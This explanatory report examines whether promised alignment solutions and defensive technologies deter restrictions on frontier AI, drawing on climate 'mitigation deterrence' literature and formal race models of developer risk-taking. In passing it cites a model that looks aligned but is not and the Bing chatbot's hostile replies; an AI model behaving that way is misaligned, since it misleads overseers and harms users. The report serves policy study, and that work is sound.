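# Do promised alignment solutions and defensive technologies weaken the case for restricting AI now?

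## What mitigation deterrence is, and what would count as it in AI

Mitigation deterrence is the prospect that introducing, or merely considering, a second remedy for some harm will reduce or delay action at the harm's source. The term comes from climate policy, where "mitigation" means cutting greenhouse gas emissions and the second remedy is usually carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for instance in new forests. *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost all scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C include some removal. Nobody has yet shown that removal works at the scale most of those scenarios assume. A government that counts on removal in 2060 can cut emissions less in 2030, but if the removal doesn't happen, the extra emissions will already be in the air.

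AI governance raises a similar question. Governments and developers can restrict frontier development, meaning work on AI models at or beyond the current highest level of capability. Or they can hold off, expecting researchers to find out how to make such models safe or other technology to limit the damage. Writers on AI have discussed whether such expectations weaken restriction, but mostly without using the climate term "mitigation deterrence".

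### The definition and the terms beside it

Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, credit the general concept of mitigation deterrence to Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, who in 2018 defined it as the prospect of "reduced or delayed mitigation" when people introduce or consider another climate intervention. The wording is deliberately broad. "Prospect" allows for policymakers averting the effect, and "consider" means that a proposal can deter mitigation before anyone has built anything. The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers both an oil company that promotes carbon removal in order to keep drilling and a modeller who has no such aim. Deterrence is not necessarily harmful, because the climate is no worse off if removal does everything the forgone emission cuts would have done.

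Many people call the same worry "moral hazard", a term from nineteenth-century insurance. According to Jebari and colleagues, early writers already complained that the term was loose, and some used it for arson by policyholders. Economists later settled on a narrower meaning, a change in the insured party's behaviour that the insurance causes and the insurer cannot detect. For example, a landlord might skip an expensive sprinkler system because the building has fire insurance, even if he would never commit arson. Moral hazard in this sense requires a second party who will bear the loss.

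Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become, or seems, safer, as when a driver with good brakes follows the car in front more closely. Unlike moral hazard, it does not require someone else to bear the consequences, since the driver still bears those of a crash. Mitigation deterrence can come about through moral hazard, risk compensation, or neither. An example of neither is when a cost-minimising computer model schedules carbon removal late in the century and a ministry copies the resulting emissions path into its plan.

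Lockley and Coffman (2016), in *Distinguishing morale hazard from moral hazard in geoengineering*, concluded that writers on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) had generally misapplied the term "moral hazard", and suggested that this may explain why experimenters had trouble finding the effects they expected. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, objected that the word "moral" makes any trade-off between geoengineering and emission cuts look like a failing of character. Neither criticism addresses whether the prospect of geoengineering reduces efforts to cut emissions.

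### How well the remedy replaces action at the source

Deterrence does harm when people overrate the remedy. McLaren (2016), in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*, drew attention to both how well decision-makers believe the remedy can substitute for emission cuts and how well it actually can. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield built on this and used the gap between the two to measure the danger. A wide gap raises the expected harm because decision-makers who think carbon removal is nearly as good as cutting emissions are more willing to cut less, and because each tonne they fail to cut does more damage when removal is a poor substitute.

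How well carbon removal substitutes for cutting emissions depends on the goal. If a government cares only about how much carbon dioxide is in the air, removal is a fairly close substitute, though carbon stored in a forest can escape if the forest burns. If the government also wants cleaner city air or jobs in new industries, removal is a worse substitute because it provides little of either. An adviser who defines the goal narrowly will therefore judge removal more adequate than one who defines it broadly, even if they agree on all the technical facts.

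Jebari and colleagues think this framing is a mistake. An insurer can only set the price of a policy, so it has to take the customer's carelessness as given, but a government can adopt carbon removal together with measures that keep emission cuts on course. They add that almost every credible pathway needs both, so a debate about replacing one with the other concerns options that do not exist and may lead politicians to believe that replacement is possible. They would compare whole policy packages instead. Their objection is a good reason not to treat deterrence as inevitable, but it does not refute the concept, which they keep in their own scheme as one of the paths a package might produce.

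Reynolds (2014) argues in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation* that a policy meant to minimise climate risk should not restrict research on a remedy merely because the remedy might deter mitigation. Most writers on deterrence, including McLaren, accept this.

### Three routes and their estimated size

In *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*, McLaren (2020) divided deterrence into three types and estimated how much carbon each could add to the air between 2020 and 2100, beyond what a 1.5 °C goal allows.

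| Type of deterrence | Low (Gt of carbon) | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 50 | 156 | 229 |
| Rebounds | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total | 371 | 444 | 545 |

In the simplest route, *substitution and failure*, a plan replaces some emission cuts with future removal that then does not happen. McLaren started from the amounts of removal in climate scenarios, which were 71 to 281 Gt in a survey by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and up to 327 Gt in a study that also included machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air. He estimated that about 70% of this removal, or roughly 50 to 229 Gt, replaces cuts that the same models would otherwise make. The remaining 30% is additional to the cuts, so its failure would not count as deterrence. In one study he cites, when modellers gave the European Union the option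 of burning biomass and storing the carbon, the cut in emissions from buildings by 2050 shrank from 87% to 36%, and the cut from industry from 78% to 65%, while the overall target stayed the same.

*Rebounds* are extra emissions that the remedy itself causes. Oil companies inject captured carbon dioxide into old wells to push out more oil. For each additional barrel, they store about 82 kg of carbon, and the barrel later releases 117 to 155 kg. Growing biomass can also push farming onto land that held carbon in its soil or trees. McLaren's range for rebounds covers only these two effects.

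The third type, *imagined offsets*, is closest to what people usually mean by moral hazard. McLaren gives the example of volunteers who plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes, and so do the organisers, the landowner and perhaps a firm that buys credits for the same trees. At most one of these offsets is real. Each party behaves reasonably given what it believes, but together they count on far more removal than anyone has promised or delivered.

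To estimate the size of this effect, McLaren assumed that people will be most tempted to put off cuts that cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because advocates often quote a lower price for removal. Those cuts total about 543 Gt of carbon. He subtracted the emissions that the 1.5 °C budget still permits (80 to 176 Gt) and the removal already in the scenarios (71 to 281 Gt), which left 182 to 297 Gt. The result is larger for the scenarios with the least removal, because more of the expensive cuts remain for people to put off. This is why the bottom line of the table adds a falling row to two rising ones.

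McLaren converts the total into a temperature rise of up to 1.4 °C, which assumes both the high total and a climate at the most sensitive end of the accepted range. At the median sensitivity, the same carbon adds 0.6 to 0.9 °C. He describes the exercise as a plausible worst case. It assumes that removal fails completely and that every expensive cut is at risk, and it leaves out the possibility that talk of removal might spur people to cut emissions faster. He looks at the worst case because nobody can go back and cut the emissions of the 2020s once removal has failed in the 2060s. He therefore estimates how much carbon deterrence could affect, not how much deterrence has happened.

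Grant and colleagues used a model of the world energy system that finds the cheapest way to stay within a carbon budget. They distinguished deterrence across time, where the prospect of carbon removal later is used to justify emissions now, from deterrence across sectors, where removal lets one industry go on emitting while others cut. In one set of runs, they made removal uncertain, with a fixed probability that it would become available after 2030. A 20% chance of failure was enough to justify cutting carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 by an additional 3 to 17 billion tonnes. The largest cut was for the tighter of their two targets, 1.75 °C, where the best level of emissions in 2030 fell from about 29 billion tonnes to about 12. A 20% risk justifies such a large cut because, in the model, a decade of delay followed by failure puts the 1.75 °C target out of reach.

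In another set of runs, Grant and colleagues had planners expect removal within ten years, decade after decade, and never get it. Warming passed the target by 0.2 to 0.3 °C. For the 1.75 °C target, the excess was more than 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 110 Gt of carbon in McLaren's units. That is far below his totals but within his range for substitution and failure, the only one of his three types that this scenario resembles. The comparison is rough because the temperature targets differ. Grant and colleagues also ran the opposite case, in which planners cut emissions as if removal would never come, then used it in addition when it did. End-of-century warming fell by up to 0.5 °C. Whether removal acted as a substitute for emissions cuts or a complement to them depended entirely on what the planners did.

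More recently, *Beyond 'doing both'* (Markusson and colleagues, 2026) said that deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of 0.3 to 1.5 °C, citing work by McLaren and by Grant and colleagues. The top of the range is slightly above McLaren's maximum, which is a worst-case sum. The bottom is the larger of Grant and colleagues' two figures and comes from a scenario that assumes failure. Quoting the two figures as a single range makes them look like the uncertainty around one measurement. SRM360's *Mitigation displacement*, a page about sunlight reflection and its effect on climate policy, still lists as an open question how much removal policies have actually delayed emission cuts.

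### The same elements in AI

In the AI case, the harm is large-scale damage from advanced systems. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) distinguishes accidents, in which a system does something no one intended, from misuse, in which a person uses a system for an attack.

In AI, action at the source means restriction, which is any law, treaty or developer's commitment that limits, delays or sets conditions on training or releasing the most capable models. A licence required before a large training run would count, as would a company's pledge to stop if a model passed some threshold of danger. The AI industry usually uses "mitigation" to mean a safeguard on a model or on the product around it. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, uses the word for measures such as classifiers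 and the monitoring of end users. A climate writer would not call these mitigation, because they don't act at the source. Mitigation deterrence in AI, following the climate usage, is a loss of restriction, and better safeguards are among the things that might cause it.

The promised solution is a technical remedy that people expect but that does not yet work at the scale needed. Three kinds matter for AI:

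- Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The promise is a breakthrough that would hold for systems much more capable than present ones.
- Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do the research that is supposed to make later AI systems safe. Here the promise is that safety work will speed up along with capability.
- Defensive technology reduces the harm AI can do without limiting the AI itself. Software that finds and repairs security holes automatically is one example, and early detection of new pathogens is another.

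The people who might be deterred are those who could impose the restriction. For laws and treaties, they are legislators, regulators and diplomats. For a company's own commitments, they are the executives who decide what to train and release.

Guest and colleagues come closest to describing mitigation deterrence in AI, though they do not use the term. They warn that alignment work might create a "false sense of security" by persuading developers, regulators or the public that risks are low, who might then fail to take precautions such as a licensing regime for frontier development. This could happen if a system looks aligned but is not, or if developers do safety work mainly for show. It could also happen if a technique works well on present systems but fails on more capable ones, so that society mistakes a temporary calm for a permanent one. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose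 hostile replies alarmed many users in 2023. Microsoft could probably have suppressed that behaviour with existing methods. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been fortunate that it did not, because the episode did little damage and made more people aware of the problem.

McLaren's types fit this material tolerably well, although the match is an inference that neither side has drawn. Substitution and failure would occur if a false sense of security led a regulator to drop a licensing plan and the technique then failed on later models. Rebounds resemble what Guest and colleagues call the relative progress problem. A better aligned model is more useful and earns more, and the developer can spend the money on training a more capable successor. Safety research can also yield ideas for building stronger systems, although Guest and colleagues doubt that this adds much when so many people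 are already trying to build them. Imagined offsets would occur if a developer, a regulator and an insurer each left out their own precautions because they expected the same breakthrough. No one has documented a case of this in AI.

Guest and colleagues also describe a case closer to risk compensation, which is the term they use for it. An unsafe model is too risky for its developer to release. Some alignment work then makes it safe enough for the developer's interests, but society, which would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, would still be better off without it. This can happen even if everyone judges the model's safety correctly, so it does not depend on a false promise. They call the range between the developer's safety threshold and society's a "dangerous valley". Despite these warnings, they firmly support alignment work and expect its benefits to outweigh the problems.

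The gap between perceived and actual substitutability also exists in AI. If researchers solve alignment for one company's models, other developers can still build unaligned ones. The forum post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* bases its case for regulating hardware and data mainly on this point. An aligned model also obeys an owner who means harm. A legislator who hears "alignment is nearly solved" and concludes that the risk is nearly gone has therefore overrated the substitute, even if the technical claim is true. As in climate policy, how well the substitute works depends on the goal. Alignment replaces restriction better if the only worry is that a given system will disobey its developer than if the worry includes war, crime or concentrated power.

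Restriction and technical remedies can also support each other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that companies have a strong incentive to develop safety measures when regulation bars them from selling a product without those measures. If a government dropped such a restriction because it expected a technical solution, it would remove one of the reasons companies have to develop that solution.

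### A test for deterrence

Mitigation deterrence has occurred if someone promised a solution, decision-makers relied on that promise, and restrictions on AI would otherwise have been stronger. It does harm if the solution then falls short of the promise.

Suppose a legislature drafts a licensing rule for frontier AI development and later drops it. This is mitigation deterrence if legislators would have passed the rule had they not expected alignment to make it unnecessary. If the rule never had the votes, it is not deterrence, even if legislators often mentioned alignment in the debate. If they dropped the rule because of the promise and the promise came true in time, deterrence still occurred, but it caused none of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

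Promises are usually easy to find, because developers and research programmes publish their aims. It is harder to establish that a decision-maker relied on one, since they may cite a promise without believing it, or believe it and cite something else. An insincere citation doesn't show whether the promise affected the decision. A minister who wants to avoid regulating may find it easier to do so when he can point to a coming solution, and without that excuse public pressure might have forced him to act. The decision therefore has to be compared with what would have happened if the promise had not been available at all, as a belief or as an argument.

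Any claim about deterrence is weakest in its comparison with that other world. McLaren noted in 2016 that researchers still had difficulty detecting the effect in practice, and climate policy at least has emission targets to compare with results. McLaren also expects deterrence to appear mostly as a failure to increase effort. In AI, this would mean that parliaments didn't pass laws and companies didn't make pledges that they otherwise would have, which leaves few traces.

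Two other causes can weaken restrictions on AI even when no one has promised a solution. One is competition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that even if safety research succeeded completely, developers could still be under pressure to be first, because an aligned system would be worth racing for. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which gathered thousands of signatures but led to no pause. The letter's failure is weak evidence for any single cause, since it could be explained by competition, disbelief in the danger, or confidence that alignment would arrive in time.

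States also compete. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up rules because they believe that regulating would lose them the lead. Koonin, in a paper hosted by the Hoover Institution, reports that the American president withdrew an ambitious draft order on AI, saying that he did not want to get in the way of American leadership, and later issued a weaker one. The stated reason is competition, so this would count as deterrence only if there were evidence that expected safety solutions also influenced the decision.

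The other cause is the value of the technology itself. A government may accept a risk that it estimates correctly because it wants better medicine or faster growth. The decision may be a bad one, but the government was not misled by a safety promise. This cause is harder to separate from the effect of a promise when alignment makes a model more useful, because the same research then gives the government more to lose by restricting the model and seems to reduce the need to restrict it. The test in such cases is whether the decision-maker would have restricted more if the benefits had been the same but there had been no safety promise. The same test applies to competition, with the rivalry held fixed and the promise removed.

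Whether a promise has fallen short also depends on when it was due. An alignment method that arrives three years after the models it was meant for has failed for those models, even if it works perfectly afterwards. A promise without a date is difficult to call broken. McLaren points to fusion power, which its advocates still typically say is 30 to 50 years away after decades of research.

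## Formal models of when safety advances lead developers to take more risk

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which alignment work makes an AI system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Whether this happens depends on how developers respond when their systems become safer, which economists and political scientists have modeled mathematically. Most of these models cover completed safety work, so they describe risk compensation and not the effects of promised solutions. They are still relevant to restricting AI because a developer that holds back a dangerous system is restricting itself, and a safety advance can remove its reason for doing so.

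### One developer

The simplest model is in *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post by the economist Philip Trammell. People outside an AI company do an amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses C, which represents how capable its system is and how widely the company deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe at once (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) or proves safe. The probability that it proves safe, called survival, is e^(−C/S). Survival is 1 if the company deploys nothing, falls as C rises, and is higher for any given C when S is higher.

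A catastrophe is worth 0 to the company and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. The company's expected payoff is therefore (C + k) × e^(−C/S). Raising C a little increases the first factor and shrinks the second. The company does best where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative is zero:

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0, so C = S − k.

If S is below k, the company deploys nothing, because even a weak system would put too much at risk. Above that point, each extra unit of safety work leads the company to add one unit of capability, and the survival probability becomes e^(−(1 − k/S)). When k is positive, this falls as S grows, so more safety work makes catastrophe more likely. With k = 1, the formulas give these values, with and without an upper limit of 1 on capability:

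| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 1 | Survival, limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.90 |

The company acts rationally in every row. Without a limit, its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2, then 1.9, then 4.1 as safety work increases, because the larger prize outweighs the lower chance of collecting it.

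Trammell explains the result by comparing safety work to a fall in the price of capability. The company wants both capability and survival, and has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Doubling S doubles the capability it can have at any given chance of survival, just as a better way of growing carrots lets a shopper buy more carrots without giving up any potatoes. If k = 0, the company uses the whole gain to increase capability, and its chance of survival stays at e^(−1), or 0.37, however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, the company has something to lose at the start, so it holds back at first, but it accepts a lower chance of survival once S is high enough. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the company considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical.

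The result depends on safety work helping more at high levels of capability than at low ones, not on the exact formula for survival. In a reply to a reader, Trammell tried 1 − C²/S with k = 0, and the company again cancelled out all the safety work, this time with survival stuck at two thirds. Work that made a medium-strength system much safer but did little for the strongest would give the company less reason to increase capability.

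The upper limit changes the result more. Once the company has reached a capability of 1, it cannot respond to further safety work by deploying more, so further safety work only improves survival. As safety work increases, survival therefore follows a U shape, falling from 1 to 0.61 and then climbing back towards 1. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements created an industry that had accidents, and later improvements made each flight much less dangerous. Passengers gain little from a plane flown recklessly, so airlines had little reason to turn the later improvements into speed. Racing drivers gain a lot from going slightly faster, which may be why Trammell finds the evidence for risk compensation especially strong in American stock-car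 racing.

In the model, a limit on capability has the same effect whether it comes from engineering, a law or a treaty, provided that it binds. Restriction and safety work are therefore complements over part of the range. Increasing S from 2 to 10 raises survival by 29 percentage points with a limit of 1, but lowers it by 20 points without a limit. Trammell mentions policies that both increase safety work and cap capability as one way around this problem.

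Suppose instead that a company always believes its safety work has achieved twice as much as it really has. It then chooses C = 2S − k, and actual survival is e^(−(2 − k/S)). With k = 1 and no limit, survival is 0.37, 0.22 and 0.17 for S = 1, 2 and 4, compared with 1, 0.61 and 0.47 for a company that judges correctly. At S = 1, the misjudgement alone leads a company that would have deployed nothing to take a 63% risk. This misjudgement is the model's closest equivalent to the gap between perceived and actual substitutability that McLaren used for carbon removal.

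Trammell expects compensation usually to be partial, because capability has limits and companies take time to respond, and he does not claim that it is large in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may be an example of compensation. It makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

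### The objection that nobody is holding back

A commenter on Trammell's post pointed out that compensation needs "meaningful restraint". A company can respond to safety work by taking more risk only if fear of an accident was keeping it well below what it could otherwise do. The commenter did not think this was happening and suggested that it might never happen, in which case AI development would continue at full speed until it turned out very well or very badly. Safety work would then be purely beneficial, because it would improve the safety of systems that companies were going to build anyway.

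The commenter also argued that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are. When most developers are holding back, the most dangerous one is the one who underestimates the risk and goes ahead alone. Research that corrects this developer's view could reduce the danger even if it leads others to become less cautious.

Trammell accepted that companies were showing little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change. Existing systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear of catastrophe gave companies little reason to hold back. If a later system offered enormous benefits along with a large risk of disaster, a company might stop far short of what it could build. It would then have much more room to respond to a safety advance by building more capable systems.

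The objection counts against the idea that safety work is already making companies more reckless, but it offers less reassurance that safety advances won't weaken support for restriction. If no developer is holding back voluntarily, only a government can hold them back, so it matters whether legislators become less willing to restrict AI when they hear of a safety advance. A model of a company's choice does not cover how legislators respond.

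### Competing companies

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) adds competitors. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

In the model, each company faces a curve showing the best performance it can get at each level of safety, and it can get more performance by accepting more risk. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer. But its rivals can now get more performance at the old level of risk, and a company that doesn't improve its performance may lose the market. Each company therefore moves along the new curve towards higher performance and lower safety. This can cancel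 the whole gain in safety, even if no company becomes careless.

Competition increases risk compensation in a way that Trammell's one-developer model leaves out. In that model, extra capability is valuable for itself. Under competition, it also takes business from rivals, and part of the damage from a disaster falls on people outside the company. Modeling Cooperation lists such outside harms and the absence of regulation among the conditions that make risk compensation worse.

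Safety gains last when companies are already at the *performance boundary*, where further performance is too expensive to buy in practice. A company at the boundary can't use a breakthrough to increase performance, so it keeps the added safety. In one run of the app, successive safety insights did not raise overall safety until alignment had become cheap enough for the companies to reach the boundary.

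Oddly, small safety improvements do the most good when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. Companies that care somewhat have slowed down and have room to speed up again, so Modeling Cooperation says that only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help in their case. This matches the commenter's point about restraint. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) used a related model and also found that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety when developers differ little in how much they care about it.

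Modeling Cooperation considers it unlikely in practice that a safety breakthrough would raise total risk, because the improvement would have to carry over to every level of performance and the race would have to follow a particular rule for deciding who wins. Trammell's more pessimistic result relies on a similar assumption about performance, since safety work in his model reduces the risk of even the most capable system. Alignment methods that work on present models but fail on stronger ones would not satisfy this assumption. But if safety research also helps engineers build more powerful systems, it raises the limit on performance, and developers again offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation expects less of this offsetting than when companies start far from the limit.

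### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a military or political advantage. Each state's technical knowledge rises from level 1 to level 3 at partly random times. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, which gives it a reason to wait.

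Winning the race is worth 0 to a state, losing it −e, and a disaster −1, where e is between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the states. Because e is below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one example with low enmity (e = 0.3), one state has reached level 2 and the other is still at level 1. If the most capable version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy that version at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind stays out, and the states use their most capable versions only if it catches up. Above about 20%, neither state uses its most capable version until one of them has mastered the technology.

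Suppose that engineers reduce the risk per deployment from 22% to 15%. With the other values in the example unchanged, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. Further progress lowers that chance, but even at a risk of 5% per deployment, the bottom of the example's range, the race would still end in disaster about 5% of the time. That is slightly more often than at the start, even though the engineers would have removed three quarters of the risk per deployment. These figures are optimistic because Stafford and colleagues assume that the states manage to coordinate on the least dangerous outcome available to them.

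When enmity is higher, safety improvements more reliably reduce the overall risk. Bitter rivals are willing to deploy dangerous versions anyway, so making those versions safer changes their behaviour less. Enmity itself never reduces the risk of disaster in the model. It can lead a trailing state to cut corners if that state is still close enough to have a chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found this tendency among human players.

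Stafford and colleagues class the states' response to safer technology as risk compensation, not moral hazard.

### Low risk and the end of cooperation

Rivals may slow down together even without a law if both fear the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examined when two profit-seeking firms would slow down. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

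Under *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. Under *pacing*, firms that start together at the threshold move forward with it at speed g and run no risk. A firm with a lead may first wait for its rival to catch up, unless safety is so far behind that the loss from waiting would be too great.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is. In the simplest case, it is the constant risk of disaster per unit of time when the leading firm is beyond the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) and permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and which one occurs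 depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, values from one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a constant hazard of 0.6, the firms can pace and avoid all risk. If a technical advance cuts the hazard by a third, to 0.4, pacing breaks down because each moment beyond the threshold is less dangerous. The firms then race, staying beyond the threshold and facing a hazard of 0.4 for as long as the race lasts.

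Safety advances that make the threshold move faster have the opposite effect. With g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.4 now rules out racing. A firm that keeps pace with the threshold is already growing at nine tenths of its maximum speed, so it has little to gain by moving past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that faster safety progress favours pacing, assuming that the hazard rises less and less steeply with distance from the threshold.

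The comparison suggests that different technical remedies could have opposite effects on restraint. Alignment research that lets firms safely build stronger systems corresponds to a faster-moving threshold and should make restraint easier to sustain. A measure that only makes a premature system less likely to end in disaster corresponds to a lower hazard and could make restraint harder. Real research may do both. The model takes the threshold's speed as given and known to both firms, so it doesn't cover how they would act if they merely hoped the threshold would speed up.

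Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can develop a model internally for some time before its rival notices can build a lead that the rival's later response does not erase. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who track internal research. They report that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier" and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. If the companies do slow down, they will also create a condition for risk compensation, because they will have restraint to relax when safety improves.

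### How much of a safety gain a race gives back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this trade-off. It models AI companies ("labs") as they progress from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, but each lab considers only its own expected loss from the risk it adds.

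In the baseline, three labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and take 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the calibration as an illustration. The gap depends heavily on such inputs. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

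Gan then varied how much useful knowledge each month of safety research produces, leaving the labs' competition unchanged:

| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Catastrophe risk if labs kept spending 50% | Share that racing labs choose | Catastrophe risk at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% |
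| 2 | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% |

When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls by 9 points, compared with 12 if the labs didn't speed up in response. Across the three improvements in the table, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Safety research still reduces risk substantially, a much better result than in Trammell's model without a limit. One reason is that the labs have limited room to speed up. They can raise their research share only from 50% to 95%, since the remaining 5% goes to safety, and this shortens development only from 18 months to 14.6.

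Labs can also race faster when safety research is less productive. A lab slows down to learn more about safety before stronger systems arrive. If it would learn little in the extra months, it has no reason to wait. If it would learn a lot, much of the danger will already be gone by the time those systems arrive, so another month adds little. A lab therefore has the most reason to slow down when safety research works moderately well, so lowering people's hopes for alignment would not necessarily make them more cautious and could even speed up a race.

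The common rule also relaxes when safety research becomes more productive. With a 25% increase in productivity, the research share under the rule rises from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. The technical advance would deter whoever is in charge of the rule from restricting as much, but this is harmless if the advance is real, because the labs would still be safer.

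Spending more on safety has a similar effect to making safety research more productive. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowered the risk from 75% to 53.6%, with racing labs putting all the rest into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed lowered the risk to 4.1%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce the danger without slowing the race. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

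### Safety that someone merely expects

Unlike finished safety work, a promised solution may never arrive. The following example is this report's own and uses invented numbers. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and has a probability of 0.1 unless an alignment solution arrives in time. The expected loss without a solution is 100 units. A regulator can remove the risk entirely by restricting AI development, but this forgoes benefits worth 40 units.

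If nobody had promised a solution, the regulator would restrict, because it would lose 40 by restricting and 100 by going ahead. Suppose it believes a solution is 70% likely. It then expects to lose 0.3 × 100 = 30 by going ahead, so it doesn't restrict. If the true chance is only 30%, the expected loss from going ahead is 70, more than the 40 it would have lost by restricting. This case meets the test for harmful deterrence.

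The regulator changes its decision at a probability of 60%, where going ahead and restricting have the same expected loss of 40. An exaggerated promise does harm only if it moves the regulator's estimate from below 60% to above it. Raising the estimate from 10% to 50% doesn't change the decision. An estimate of 90% when the true probability is 65% also does no harm, because going ahead is still the better choice.

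Many proposals would only delay AI development. Suppose that a delay also causes a loss of 40, and that afterwards the regulator faces the same 0.1 probability of the same catastrophe unless the solution has arrived. Each percentage point that the delay adds to the solution's chance of arriving reduces expected loss by 1 unit, so the delay is worthwhile only if it adds more than 40 points. If the chance is 30% without a delay, it has to exceed 70% with one.

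A regulator that already puts the chance of success at 70% can never justify such a delay, since even certainty would add only 30 percentage points. Optimism about the solution therefore counts against delay, however useful the extra time would be. A pessimist may also reject delay if he thinks the time would achieve little. People who disagree about whether a pause would help or slow alignment research disagree about how much it would raise the chance of success. If a pause slowed the research enough, it would lower that chance.

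The regulator might do better to announce that developers may go ahead if the solution arrives and must stop if it doesn't. It then incurs the loss of 40 only if the solution fails. Its expected loss is 12 if the solution's chance is 70% and 28 if the chance is 30%, so this policy beats both going ahead and restricting outright, and a wrong estimate does less damage. This is similar to the hedging that Grant and colleagues recommended for carbon removal, except that a regulator of AI can wait for news before incurring any loss.

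Conditional restriction works only if the regulator can recognise failure in time and still has the power to act. Suppose its tests miss half of the failed solutions, which then go ahead at an expected loss of 100. If the true chance of success is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100) = 49, which is worse than restricting from the start. A solution that appears to work can therefore undermine this policy more than one that obviously hasn't arrived.

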